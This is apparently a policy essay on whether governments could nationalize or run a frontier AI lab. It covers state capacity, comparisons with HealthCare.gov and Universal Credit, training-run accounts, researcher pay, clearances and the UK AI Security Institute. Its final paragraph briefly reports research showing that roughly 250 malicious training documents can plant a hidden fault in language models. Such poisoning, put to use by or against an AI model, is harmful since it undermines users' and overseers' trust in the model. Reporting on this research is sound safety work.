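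Anyone who says an AI lab is so different that governments' earlier projects hold no lessons for it is making the Czech manager's mistake. Much of a state lab's work would be familiar, such as putting up a building, connecting it to the grid, buying computers and running a payroll. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors advise managers who can't find a precedent for a whole project to break it into parts and look for precedents for each. In a state lab, the research would be the part with the weakest precedents in government, though private labs have done it many times.

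The case for comparing the lab with another class of projects is more credible when it counts that class's failures too. Lockwood does this with government supercomputers, including those delivered late. Someone who cites the atomic bomb but leaves out the government research programmes that produced little has just picked a flattering case. Sceptics who treat the bomb as an exception need to meet the same standard. Cowen does give a reason for treating it as one, but his reason concerns who built today's AI models and does not draw on the record of government software.

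### How much a bad record should change the forecast

Suppose someone settles on a class and concludes that a state has a 30% chance of being able to run a frontier lab. That number and all the others in this example are invented. The person then learns that the state has a bad IT record. How far the forecast should move depends on how common bad records are among states that could run a lab, compared with states that couldn't. Say that 80% of capable states have a bad record, and 95% of incapable ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives

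P(capable | bad record) = (0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.70) = 0.24 / 0.905 ≈ 26.5%

The forecast drops by only three and a half points. Now suppose the person instead learns that the state has a problem that would affect both kinds of work, such as an inability to hire specialists. If 20% of capable states and 80% of incapable ones have this problem, the same formula gives 0.06 / 0.62, or about 10%.

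The arithmetic is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary states, of which 300 are capable.

| What we learn about the state | Capable states like this | Incapable states like this | Chance that the state is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad IT record | 240 | 665 | 26.5% |
| Good IT record | 60 | 35 | 63% |
| Cannot hire specialists | 60 | 560 | 10% |
| Can hire specialists | 240 | 140 | 63% |

Because 905 of the 1,000 states have a bad IT record, a bad record is only weak evidence that a state couldn't run a frontier AI lab, but a good one would be strong evidence that it could. Whether a government does much better or much worse than others at IT is therefore more informative than whether it has had a disaster at all.

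Trouble hiring for IT lowers the forecast a lot only if the lab would have the same trouble. If a legislature let the lab ignore civil service pay scales, many states that couldn't hire programmers for a tax agency might still be able to hire AI researchers. If 60% of the states that could run a lab had trouble hiring for IT, instead of 20%, learning of the trouble would lower the forecast only to about 24%.

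The hiring problem and the bad record also shouldn't count as separate reasons to lower the forecast. If every state that can't hire specialists ends up with a bad record, someone who already knows about the hiring problem learns nothing more from the record, and the forecast stays at 10%. Nighohossian's examples would then matter mainly as clues to causes. *State capacity*, a post on the historical political economy blog Broadstreet, makes a related argument for studying what goes into a government's ability to act rather than inferring that ability from results.

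Rules meant to reduce corruption are a plausible shared cause of poor performance in government software projects and AI labs. Rich (2023), in *Outsourcing Bureaucracy to Evade Accountability*, finds that in developing countries such rules can make it harder for agency directors to recruit experts and spend their budgets. But Rich also describes officials who get round the rules by paying outside organisations, which face looser ones, to do the agency's work. In those cases the obstacle comes from the agency's legal form, and the same state can do better under another form.

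### Work and results that managers can see

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson gave a reason why success at one public task might not carry over to another. He sorted agencies by whether managers can observe what employees do and whether they can observe the results.

| Type of agency | Can managers see the work? | Can they see the results? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
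| Production | Yes | Yes | Paying out retirement benefits |
| Procedural | Yes | No | An army in peacetime |
| Craft | No | Yes | An army at war |
| Coping | No | No | Police on patrol |

Managers of a production agency can set targets and check whether staff meet them. Managers of a procedural agency tend to rely on rules, because they can check little besides whether people followed them. A craft agency has to hire people it trusts, give them room and judge them by what they achieve. An army is a procedural agency in peacetime and a craft agency in war, because war changes what its commanders can see. Officers who did well at inspections may be poor at fighting, so a record from one setting can mislead about another even when the organisation and its staff stay the same.

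Running a finished benefits system is production work, because officials can count the claims staff process and the payments that arrive on time. Building the system is closer to procedural work. Until it goes live, senior officials mostly see plans, meetings and milestones, which can all look fine even when the software doesn't work. Agencies could check the results afterwards, but McKinsey found that they rarely do.

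AI research is mostly craft. An official who watched a researcher's experiments fail for a week couldn't tell whether the week had been wasted, but tests soon show how a finished model compares with its rivals. Keeping thousands of chips running is production work, while making a model safe, or good for the public, is closer to coping because success is so hard to observe. The lab that Schneier and Sanders want, which would weigh public costs and benefits before training anything, might struggle to know whether it was succeeding, as might a private lab with the same aims. In *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, Wilson (1993) advises public agencies whose goals are hard to define to look at how private schools, colleges and hospitals cope with that problem.

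On this view, a good tax agency is better evidence that a state could operate a data centre than that it could direct research. The typology explains why that might be so, but it doesn't measure how often agencies that are good at one type of work are also good at another. Wilson also stressed constraints that all four types of agency share. A public manager generally can't keep unspent money at the end of the year, can't freely hire, fire or buy, and has to pursue goals that other people set. A craft agency under those constraints would have trouble giving its staff the freedom they need.

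### One capacity or many

Political scientists have tried to measure whether a government that does one thing well tends to do others well. They call a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do its state capacity. Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, divide it into raising revenue, keeping control by force, and administration. They collected 21 indicators for the years 1960 to 2015, including tax revenue, the number of police officers, how often a country holds a census, and experts' ratings of its bureaucracy. Nobody can observe capacity directly, so they treated it as a hidden quantity that influences all the indicators:

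x = c + λy + error

Here x is a country's score on one indicator in one year, y is its hidden capacity that year, λ is how strongly the indicator responds to capacity, and c is a constant. If taxing, policing and administering were separate abilities, a model with two or three hidden quantities should have fitted the data and distinguished between them. Hanson and Sigman tried both, but only the model with one hidden quantity consistently converged. They conclude that the three abilities are distinct in concept but depend on one another in practice, since armies and officials need revenue and tax collectors need enforcement.

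This is the best evidence that performance carries over from one public task to another, but it supports the IT argument less than it seems to. If capacity is a single trait, then a state's armed forces and tax receipts are also evidence about its ability to run a lab, and a sceptic can't count only its websites. The comparison also covers up to 163 countries a year, from very weak states to very strong ones. Across a whole school, taller children read better because they are older, but you can't use height to pick out the best reader in one class. The few states that might build a frontier lab are more like one class. None of the 21 indicators measures software or research, and the larger models may have failed to converge only because the data were too thin to separate the abilities.

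Daniel Gingerich studied public agencies in Latin America and found that bureaucratic capacity varied more between organisations in the same country than between countries. Taylor's *State Capacity, Politicization, and Why it Matters in Brazil* used records on 300,000 federal civil servants to measure capacity separately in 95 agencies. Katherine Bersch and Francis Fukuyama surveyed Brazilian officials about how much freedom their agencies should have. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Two Faces of Autonomy*, Bersch and Fukuyama advise against one policy for all agencies and recommend looking at what each can do. These findings are compatible with Hanson and Sigman's, because a national average can be meaningful even when agencies differ widely.

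In *Patchwork Leviathan* (2020), the sociologist Erin Metz McDonnell draws on nearly two years of fieldwork in West Africa to study four unusually effective and honest units of Ghana's government: a monetary policy group in the central bank, a research division in the finance ministry, the commercial courts, and a branch of the telecommunications regulator. She argues that weak states often spread their few skilled people so thinly that they achieve little anywhere, and that gathering enough of them in one place can produce an excellent organisation. The units also gave several people the same skills and information, which kept work going when someone was away, as she explains in Notre Dame's *On the Ground in Ghana*.

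Studying only successful agencies can mislead, since failed ones may have had the same features. McDonnell therefore compared each unit with a similar one in the same parent organisation. She also used historical cases from Nigeria, Kenya, Brazil and China. Anthony DeMattee, who reviewed the book in *Bureaucrats at Work* (2021), thinks this deals with the selection problem but wonders whether pockets of effectiveness arise only where the work needs technical expertise. That limit would hardly matter for an AI lab, whose work is technical. Size might matter more, because a small group of economists needs much less from the rest of the state than a lab that spends billions on chips and power.

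Even the Ghanaian units were not fully separate from the rest of the government. In the 2017 article that Opalo quotes in *Patchwork Leviathans*, McDonnell writes that such units have to manage disruptions from the wider administration they still depend on. Her explanation also requires managers who can choose their own staff, train them and shield them from interference. An AI agency that had to hire through the ordinary civil service would lack that freedom, so the government's trouble hiring software specialists would be good evidence about the agency too.

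## How does frontier AI research differ from building a public service?

Wilson's categories suggest that paying benefits and training AI models need different kinds of management. Comparing one project of each kind from start to finish shows how much they differ in practice. Healthcare.gov is a good example of a public service because official investigators documented its history, from the law that required it to the repairs after its launch.

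### From a law to a launch day

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required HealthCare.gov for people whose state had not set up its own insurance marketplace. *HealthCare.gov* (2017), a case study by the Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General, follows the project past its launch on October 1, 2013. The agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), couldn't start with the easy applicants and add the rest later, because the site had to work for everyone the law covered.

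CMS also had to connect several IT systems and government databases so that people could choose a policy in one place. It awarded 60 contracts to 33 companies for the work, according to the research blog beSpacific's summary of another review by the watchdog. According to the case study, as quoted by The Daily Signal, the deadline was fixed but there was "a high degree of uncertainty about mission, scope, and funding".

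Only six people in the country managed to select a plan on HealthCare.gov's first day, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *ACA Website Failure Stemmed From Incompetence*. After the repairs, 5.4 million people had selected plans by the end of the first enrolment period, according to the abstract reprinted as *Cms Management For The Federal Marketplace*. The federal health department's inspector general interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors. It mainly blamed poor leadership, which left tasks unclear and delayed decisions, the trade publication Fierce Healthcare reports.

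Some public services have no single launch day. Britain's Universal Credit, which combines six benefits into one, was supposed to reach eight million households by 2017 for £2.2 billion, according to Big Issue's *Universal Credit may be costing more than the benefits system it's replacing*. In 2010 the department responsible chose an agile approach, building and testing software in small pieces. From 2012 it had to combine this with updating its old systems by the "waterfall" method, in which each stage finishes before the next begins. In 2013 it stopped for a reset. A timeline in the National Audit Office's *Universal Credit* sets out these changes.

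The National Audit Office's *Universal Credit* (2014) describes how, after the reset, the department ran the software its suppliers had already built while its own staff developed a replacement. The National Audit Office's *Rolling out Universal Credit* (2018) reports that by March 2018 the department had spent £1.9 billion and had 815,000 claimants, about a tenth of the number it expected by 2024–25. It also reports 113,000 late payments of new claims in 2017. The staged approach avoided a disastrous launch, but it was slow, and many people were still paid late.

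### From an idea to a model

Commercial labs publish little about how they train their best models, so the fullest recent account is *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The team releases almost everything. *K2-Horizon* describes six models, the largest of which has about 375 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and uses 23 billion of them for each token (a fragment of text). The largest model competes with strong open models but is weaker on expert-level science, so it is probably a little behind the frontier.

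The team made its main decisions by experimenting on small models. One decision was the learning rate, which sets how far training adjusts the parameters after each batch of text. The best rate fell roughly with the square root of a model's size:

best learning rate ∝ 1/√N

Here N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token. The largest model uses 27 times as many as the smallest, so the rule gives it a rate about 5.2 times lower. The team used 0.0008 for the smallest and 0.00014 for the largest, a 5.7-fold difference.

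Other experiments gave less clear answers. The team had planned to process 67 million tokens between adjustments, then tested scaled-down versions of that batch on small models. Halving the batch reduced the error on training text by 2.7% to 5.1%. On text held back for checking, the error fell by 1.1% for one model and 0.4% for another, and rose by 0.1% for a third. The team halved the batch anyway, which required judging how far to trust the small models.

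The main run then took 450,000 steps and 15.1 trillion tokens. The team saved a copy of the model about every 250 steps, and a program checked every half hour for jumps in the error. One jump came near step 199,555. The run restarted from 55 steps earlier, but the error jumped at almost the same place on five of the six attempts that got that far. Returning to step 196,000 solved the problem. A little later the run got stuck again, and it restarted from one saved copy more than forty times before restarting from an earlier copy got it past the problem. The team deliberately lets the program keep retrying because repeated failures alert an engineer, who decides how far back to go.

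The team next trained the model on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text and lengthened the passages it could handle from about 8,000 tokens to about 512,000. The team then made five specialist versions, for skills such as search and scientific reasoning, and merged them in a few minutes. It tested the merged model, found gaps, including trouble with unfamiliar software for running AI agents, and trained the model on examples that targeted those gaps. Training the specialists and then the merged model took 13.3 days in total. The team also tested the model's safety.

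Experiments can use more computing than training the final model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs for OpenAI's released models took 9.6% of the company's research compute spending in 2024. The figures for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest included spending on trial runs, synthetic data and unreleased models.

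Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives a different split for SmolLM3, a small open model. Its main training run took 276,480 hours of chip time, or 63% of the total, while more than 100 experiments and some debugging took the other 161,280 hours. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, which cover companies' whole research budgets rather than a single project. But the difference fits Denain and Wu's suggestion that a team behind the frontier can skip experiments others have already done, although Denain and Wu consider their own evidence on this inconclusive.

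A nationalized developer that wanted to lead would therefore probably use most of its research computing for work that never reached the public. If its spending followed OpenAI's 2024 pattern, a budget office that expected every dollar to buy part of a finished product would object to about 90% of the research computing budget.

### Six points of comparison

| | Benefit system | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
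| Goal | The law says whom to serve, but the policy's success may be hard to measure | Test scores are clear, but the abilities worth pursuing keep changing |
| Feedback | Firmest after launch, often years into the work | Minutes to days for most problems, longer for hidden faults |
| Cost of failure | People go without money or insurance | Wasted computing and lost time, until release |
| Old software | The new system must work with what other offices still run | The lab can replace most of its tools |
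| Outsiders who can block a change | Legislators, other agencies, contractors | Few during training, more at release |
| Unwritten knowledge | Mostly about rules and old systems | Mostly about which experiments to run and trust |

The goals of AI research and public services differ less than they seem to, because in both it can be hard to measure success. One aim of Universal Credit was to get another 200,000 people into work, but the National Audit Office concluded that the Department for Work and Pensions will never be able to measure whether it has done so. A lab can track its model's prediction error hour by hour, but a lower error does not necessarily mean a more capable model. Hugging Face notes that training on Wikipedia gives a lower error than training on ordinary web pages because the next word in Wikipedia is easier to predict.

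The feedback gap is only partly technical. CMS had signs of trouble well before October 2013 and didn't act on them, so faster tests alone might not have helped. A lab can also miss a fault for a long time. While training GPT-4.5, OpenAI had one that crashed the run only once every hundred or thousand steps. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* quotes OpenAI's engineers as saying it would have been easy to dismiss.

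The largest difference is how easily people can undo mistakes. The K2 team's longest return to an earlier copy of a model, on one of its smaller models, discarded about 2% of the planned steps and harmed nobody outside the project. An agency can't undo a family's missed rent that way. Large investments in models can still fail. GPT-4.5 cost customers 15 times as much as GPT-4o per input token, and Lockwood thinks it wasn't interesting enough to justify its running costs. OpenAI bore that loss, and customers could use another model.

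Labs reuse a lot of old work too, but mostly by choice. Hugging Face advises teams to start from a proven design and change only what they have tested. A benefits agency has less freedom, because it must keep paying current claimants from the old system while it builds the new one. The K2 team switched to a new mixture of training text almost halfway through its main run. An agency making a change that large might have to renegotiate contracts, get agreement from the departments whose data it uses, and perhaps ask the legislature to amend the law.

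### Knowledge that nobody writes down

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down. Government IT also depends on it, for example when only a few long-serving programmers know why a forty-year-old tax program handles a case the way it does. In AI, it matters more for choosing what to do next.

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026), J. Hallard draws on a few years of technical work at a frontier lab. Hallard describes researchers guessing the settings for a training run and making important decisions under time pressure. Some experiments succeed for reasons nobody can explain, while others disappoint and need long investigation. Hallard says a "depressingly large" part of a lab's success depends on luck, and that a few researchers can determine whether a lab leads the field or ends up in the middle of it. This is one person's testimony, without figures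 or the lab's name, and people who work on difficult problems may overestimate how much depends on colleagues like themselves.

Ted Moskovitz, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how to turn computing into better models, puts more weight on method. In an interview for Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, he describes the work as a science whose experiments reduce uncertainty before the lab commits to a large run. But he also says the most valuable skill is knowing what you can and can't conclude from an experiment, which sounds much like Hallard's judgement.

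K2-Horizon shows why both accounts are plausible. Careful scaling rules gave four models of different sizes nearly identical learning curves. But the team had to restore the 7-billion-parameter model from earlier copies 43 times and the 3.7-billion-parameter model once, though it trained both on the same text with nearly the same recipe.

Published reports leave out much of what a new team would need. For *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) had AI models read 40 reports on openly available language models and used a program to check the quotations the models gave. The reports claimed 73 new ideas in design or training, of which 19 came with a controlled test and 34 with no comparison. Four reports mentioned more than one training run. Lewis Tunstall, a researcher at Hugging Face, says in the abstract of the lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that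 mattered never appear in the final paper.

Details missing from a lab's published report may be tacit knowledge, or the lab may have recorded them and kept them secret. A state that nationalized the lab would get its internal documents, including the records of failed experiments, but would lose whatever departing staff had never written down. A state that started a new lab would get neither the documents nor the unwritten knowledge.

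Tacit knowledge also becomes easier to pass on with time. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that, after training GPT-4.5, OpenAI could have retrained GPT-4 with far fewer people because its tools had improved. Hugging Face thinks two or three people with enough computers could now do the main training of a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. So a state could probably use published methods and good engineering to build a model like those of a year or two ago, but it would depend much more on particular people if it wanted to lead the field.

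### How much of a lab looks like government IT?

Hallard also says that the daily work at frontier labs is "overwhelmingly software development". This weakens the contrast with government IT, because a lab does far more than choose experiments. The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Function | Resemblance to government IT | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research and small experiments | Low | Nobody can specify the result in advance |
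| Main training run | Low to medium | Backups and restarts are routine, but explaining a surprise is not |
| Further training and evaluation | Low to medium | Tests give scores, but staff must decide what to test |
| Data pipelines | Medium | Storing and cleaning files is familiar, but choosing the mixture is research |
| Cluster software | Medium | Keeping machines running is familiar, but the tools change quickly |
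| Security | High | Both must control access, fix weaknesses and watch for intruders |
| Public products | High | Accounts, payments and support must work every day for a huge number of people |
| Payroll, purchasing and legal compliance | Very high | The tasks are largely the same |

A bad IT record is most informative about the functions in the bottom three rows, and those functions matter. If a foreign spy copies a lab's model, the lab loses much of its lead, however good its researchers are. The largest labs' products have about a billion users, more than any national benefits system.

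Weak software engineering can also damage the research. Hugging Face had trained SmolLM3 on a trillion tokens before it found out why the model was doing worse than expected. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (jianyuh, 2025) explains that each chip held a slice of the model and should have started from different random numbers, but a bug had given them all the same ones. Research insight would not have made up for that mistake, and a state with poor programmers might make it more often.

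Hugging Face recovered by fixing the bug and starting again, which took about a week and 46,080 hours of chip time. A public lab that needed a contract change or a minister's approval to abandon a run might have carried on with the faulty model. The IT record is therefore relevant even to research if it shows that a government takes months to admit a mistake.

### If the lab stops serving the public

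A nationalized lab could close its public products, which would suit a secure national project like the one Aschenbrenner expects. It would then have fewer customers to support and no public launch dates, so the government's poor record on services such as Healthcare.gov would be weaker evidence of how well it could run the lab.

But public use also helps labs improve their models. Hallard describes a cycle in which people choose products with the best models, and labs then use their ratings, corrections and unusual requests to train the next ones. Alex Albert, a product manager on Anthropic's research team, explains how the company does this in Behind the Craft's *Inside How Anthropic Is Building the Next Claude* (2026). Officials and soldiers could give a closed lab some feedback, but from a much narrower range of tasks. The lab would also lose revenue from customers and need to replace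 it from the budget.

K2-Horizon suggests a lab can get fairly far without a mass-market product. Its makers used about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, and trained the specialist versions with simulated users and programs that checked the results. But this doesn't show that a lab could stay at the frontier that way. Some of the text and methods such a team relies on may also come from companies that do serve the public.

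A developer that must continue serving the public still gets the feedback, but it may also take on the duties of a public service. A private lab can raise its prices, turn away customers or retire a model that costs too much to run. A state-owned lab might have to offer equal access, hear appeals from people it had banned and keep old models running because schools and agencies relied on them. It would then accumulate the kind of old software that labs have so far mostly avoided. Under Sanders's plan, the companies would keep their products, and the growth of these duties would depend on how the commission used its votes.

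### When AI writes the code

Labs now leave most of their programming to AI. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In May the share was just over 80%, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Chiang's *Decomposing OpenAI Chief Scientist on Continual Learning* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has said the company's Codex system does most of its coding.

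A typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company itself calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, according to Mentat's *The lab that wants a brake*. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that their output had grown about fourfold, though people aren't always good judges of their own productivity.

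Faster coding also reduces only the time a project spends on coding. If coding takes half the time and AI makes it eight times faster, the project takes 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16 of the original time. The whole project is then about 1.8 times faster, and the work that AI didn't speed up takes eight-ninths of the new total.

In a lab, much of the remaining work is reviewing code and deciding what to try. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic and that an automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change. OpenAI's staff came to treat their own AI reviewer as a safety net and were upset when it broke, according to remarks in Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding*. A state might be reluctant to rely on such tools. If it required an official to read and approve every change, the pace of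 those reviews would limit how fast its lab could work.

AI is also improving at the judgement that Hallard thinks labs depend on. According to Anthropic figures quoted in the Air Street Press interview, the company's models picked the better next research step about 64% of the time, up from 51% the previous November. Moskovitz said the best models still had worse research taste than an average researcher, then added that he perhaps meant an average researcher at Anthropic.

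Government IT could benefit from the same coding tools, especially for replacing old programs. But the watchdog blamed Healthcare.gov's problems mainly on poor leadership, unclear tasks and slow decisions, which faster programming wouldn't have fixed. As code takes less work to write, making decisions will become a larger share of the difficulty in both kinds of work, and a nationalized developer could be short of both good research judgement and permission to act on it.

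Hallard accepts that automation could undermine the case against nationalization. A lab that depends on 200 researchers is hard to coerce, because they can leave or stop trying. If 15 executives could run the same lab with mostly automated research, it would look more like a defence contractor, which governments have long experience of managing. Hallard doesn't claim to know whether automation will be able to replace the last 50 or so researchers.

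## Could a state hire and keep the researchers?

Until AI can run a lab's research by itself, a nationalized developer will need different people from those a benefits agency needs. Government IT needs many competent engineers and managers, but someone with similar training can usually replace one who leaves, and agencies have often paid contractors instead of recruiting staff. A frontier lab also employs many engineers, but Hallard thinks a handful of specialists decide whether it leads. They work in fields as different as model design and numerical precision, so one can't easily replace another. They are also free to join a competitor, because California doesn't enforce noncompete agreements.

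A state could therefore fill thousands of ordinary technical posts and still fail to attract the few dozen people who matter most to a lab. A state might also assemble one excellent small team despite a chronic shortage of programmers, as McDonnell's units in Ghana did.

### What the government can pay

Most white-collar US civil servants are on the General Schedule, a pay scale of 15 grades with ten steps each. By law, their salary and local supplement together can't exceed level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior appointees. The Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* puts that level at $197,200. The ceiling affects experienced specialists well before the end of their careers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* shows that staff in the top grade in the Dallas area reach it at step eight, so the last two steps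 add nothing to their pay.

Agencies can pay somewhat more. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* allows up to $228,000 for senior scientific posts in agencies with an approved appraisal system. A small number of posts that the government designates as critical can pay up to level I, $253,100, or more if the president agrees. An agency can also offer a retention bonus, normally up to 25% of salary, which would bring someone at the ordinary ceiling to $246,500. A separate rule generally limits a civil servant's total pay for the year to level I and postpones anything above it.

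Contractor-operated laboratories can pay more because their staff work for a university or company and are outside the civil service pay scales. The government limits how much of each person's pay it will reimburse. The limit was $671,000 in 2025, though agency heads can make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers. Most laboratory salaries are far below the limit, so a state could pay much more through this route than it usually does.

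Federal hiring is also slow. It took an average of 101 days in the 2024 fiscal year, and OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* set a target of 80. The government's Merit Hiring Plan of May 2025 includes measures to speed up hiring, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service*. A three-month wait is a bigger problem for a frontier lab than for a tax agency, because a lab that replaces its main product every few months could spend much of a model's useful life waiting for one person to start. A sought-after researcher would also have plenty of time to accept another offer.

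### What the companies pay, and what Meta got for it

In July 2025 *The New York Times* reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years. The offers stayed high. In a passage that Marginal Revolution (2026) quoted in June, Pieter Garicano and Simon Grimm write that Meta offers salaries of over $100 million to attract the best researchers. They don't give a period. If such a package covers four years, it compares with government pay like this:

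| Route | Annual pay | Multiple of the ordinary federal ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| General Schedule ceiling | $197,200 | 1 |
| Senior scientific post | up to $228,000 | 1.2 |
| Critical post, without the president's approval | up to $253,100 | 1.3 |
| Contractor-operated laboratory, 2025 reimbursement limit | $671,000 | 3.4 |
| Package of $100 million over four years | $25 million | 127 |

These are the extreme offers, and most lab staff earn far less. Hallard estimates that total pay might be 50 times as high for a researcher at the 99th percentile as for one at the 75th. The special federal rates might therefore attract some good researchers, but not the few at the top.

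A government that could afford a frontier lab's chips could also afford the top rates for researchers. Paying 200 researchers $25 million each would cost $5 billion a year, which is 4% of the $125 billion that Garicano and Grimm say Meta will spend on chips in 2026. Justifying the salaries to voters would be harder, since each of these public employees would earn over 60 times the president's salary of $400,000.

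A state might not get a leading lab for the money either. Garicano and Grimm describe Meta as "still failing to catch up", and at the start of December 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Hallard made the same point about Meta earlier in the year, and explained it by arguing that particular combinations of researchers, leaders and mission work well together, and that a company can hire the individuals without getting the combination.

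Meta's experience shows that high pay isn't enough, which counts against the idea that a special pay scale would solve a state's staffing problem. It doesn't show that a lab can manage without high pay. Nobody knows how far behind Meta would be if it hadn't made such offers, and it was judged to have failed to catch up less than a year after its hiring drive in the summer of 2025.

### Passports and clearances

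A state lab might have to turn away many of the researchers it could afford. Normally only US citizens can hold a security clearance, and in 2025 a top-secret clearance took around eight months on average. A long-standing executive order also reserves most competitive civil service jobs for citizens and nationals. These rules matter less to an agency hiring database programmers, because it has plenty of citizens to choose from.

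AI researchers are a much more international group. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that 38% of leading AI researchers working at US institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, since many immigrants become citizens. Still, a lab that hired only citizens would exclude a large part of the field.

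A rule like this briefly disrupted a working lab in June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic responded by switching the models off for everyone.

The order used export controls, which can treat showing a technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a law firm's note to companies, warns that this can apply even when a foreign employee uses a restricted model indirectly, for example through an office tool that automatically sends it text. It is therefore harder to keep non-citizens away from a model than out of a room, especially in a lab that uses its own models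 for most of its programming.

About two weeks later, according to Evans (2026), the government let Anthropic give access to around 100 named US companies and agencies, including their foreign employees. He noted that some of Anthropic's founders were among the foreign nationals. Anthropic has since released a later version, Fable 5.2, to the public. Officials can evidently make exceptions when a rule locks out people a lab needs. But a nationalized developer doing classified work would need such exceptions all the time, and a security official could refuse or delay each one.

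A state could also draw foreign researchers to a nationalized developer in ways no company can. Hallard suggests that a government could speed up visas for the labs it favours, or require clearances for some AI work and exempt those labs. But Hallard warns that interfering with visa-holding researchers' right to work might do more damage than seizing a lab's computers.

### The American attempts to bring engineers in

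After Healthcare.gov failed, the US government set up small teams of its own technologists, whose work Sitaraman and Eyre describe in a 2023 paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. The US Digital Service repaired public systems, while 18F helped agencies build or buy software and charged them for its time. The Digital Service used a special authority to bypass ordinary hiring and make two-year appointments, which it could extend once. It employed 215 people in January 2022, and AI was a small part of their expertise. Another programme, the Presidential Innovation Fellows, had 62 people in 2020.

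Neither of the larger teams survived 2025 in its original form. On his first day back in office in January, President Trump turned the Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, the base for a cost-cutting campaign associated with Elon Musk. The new service dismissed dozens of existing staff in February, and another 21 resigned in protest. The General Services Administration closed 18F on March 1 and laid off about 90 people. In 2025 as a whole, about 317,000 people left the federal workforce and 68,000 joined, according to FEDmanager's *Federal Workforce Cuts Beating Administration Goals; Agencies to Review Senior Executive Staffing*.

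That December the same administration launched Tech Force to bring early-career technologists into government for two years. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that it had hired about 200 people by May, but only ten had started work. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November, half the goal of 1,000 for the first group. The Energy Department's chief information officer said that onboarding took a long time even after Tech Force had found people. The head of another federal technology programme wrote in a post that the legal preference for veterans had made hiring difficult, and he spent time on administrative leave because of it.

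Roughly 90 engineers a month started work between June and November, a better pace than the slow start suggests. Keeping 1,000 in post requires about 42 new people a month if everyone stays for two years, so the government could sustain the programme at the recent pace. This is reasonable evidence that it can recruit junior engineers in large numbers. In August, OPM also told agencies that at least a third of their outside hires should be early-career workers, according to *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (Newhouse, 2026).

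Junior engineers can help replace old benefits software and could do some of the work in a lab, but they lack the judgement of someone who has already trained several large models. A separate Pentagon scheme comes closer to a lab's needs. According to *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative* (Jamison, 2026), it aims to recruit hundreds of engineers with skills in AI, machine learning, automation and data systems, though they may mostly apply existing models.

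A senior researcher may worry more about the Digital Service's history than about the pay. The service took over seven years to reach 215 people and lost much of its original staff within weeks of a change of president. Lockwood similarly argues in his notes on government and AI that budget swings of 8% show a lack of commitment and drive people away. A company can also change direction or run short of cash, but its employees don't face a scheduled risk every four years.

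### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain has done better at recruiting machine learning researchers, and its AI Security Institute is the best evidence that a government can hire them. It began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million, chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. When he arrived, the department had one full-time frontier AI researcher. The government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November and gave it its present name in February 2025. By then it had a budget of about £66 million a year, and during 2025 it reported more than 100 technical staff. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

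In 2025 the institute advertised jobs for researchers and engineers at between £65,000 and £145,000. These sums combined an ordinary civil service salary with a technical allowance, which was an exception to the normal pay scale. At the top level the salary was about £69,000 and the allowance about £76,000, more than half of the total. Candidates applied through the institute's own careers page, took a practical test and had interviews with its technical staff.

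The highest British package is worth roughly $190,000, slightly less than the ordinary US federal ceiling, so a government can recruit capable AI researchers without paying more than Washington already allows. But London salaries are lower than those in San Francisco, and the institute also offered early access to unreleased models, work on AI safety at a time when many researchers worried about it, and the personal support of the prime minister, Rishi Sunak.

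Its staff have produced research that people outside government use. In 2024 the institute released Inspect, free software for testing language models, which other researchers and some AI companies have adopted. By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. In one of its studies, published in *Science*, nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 models. A model's training and instructions affected its persuasiveness more than tailoring messages to the individual did. In another study, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, its researchers found that about 250 malicious documents in the training text could plant a hidden fault in models of very different sizes, up to 13 billion parameters.

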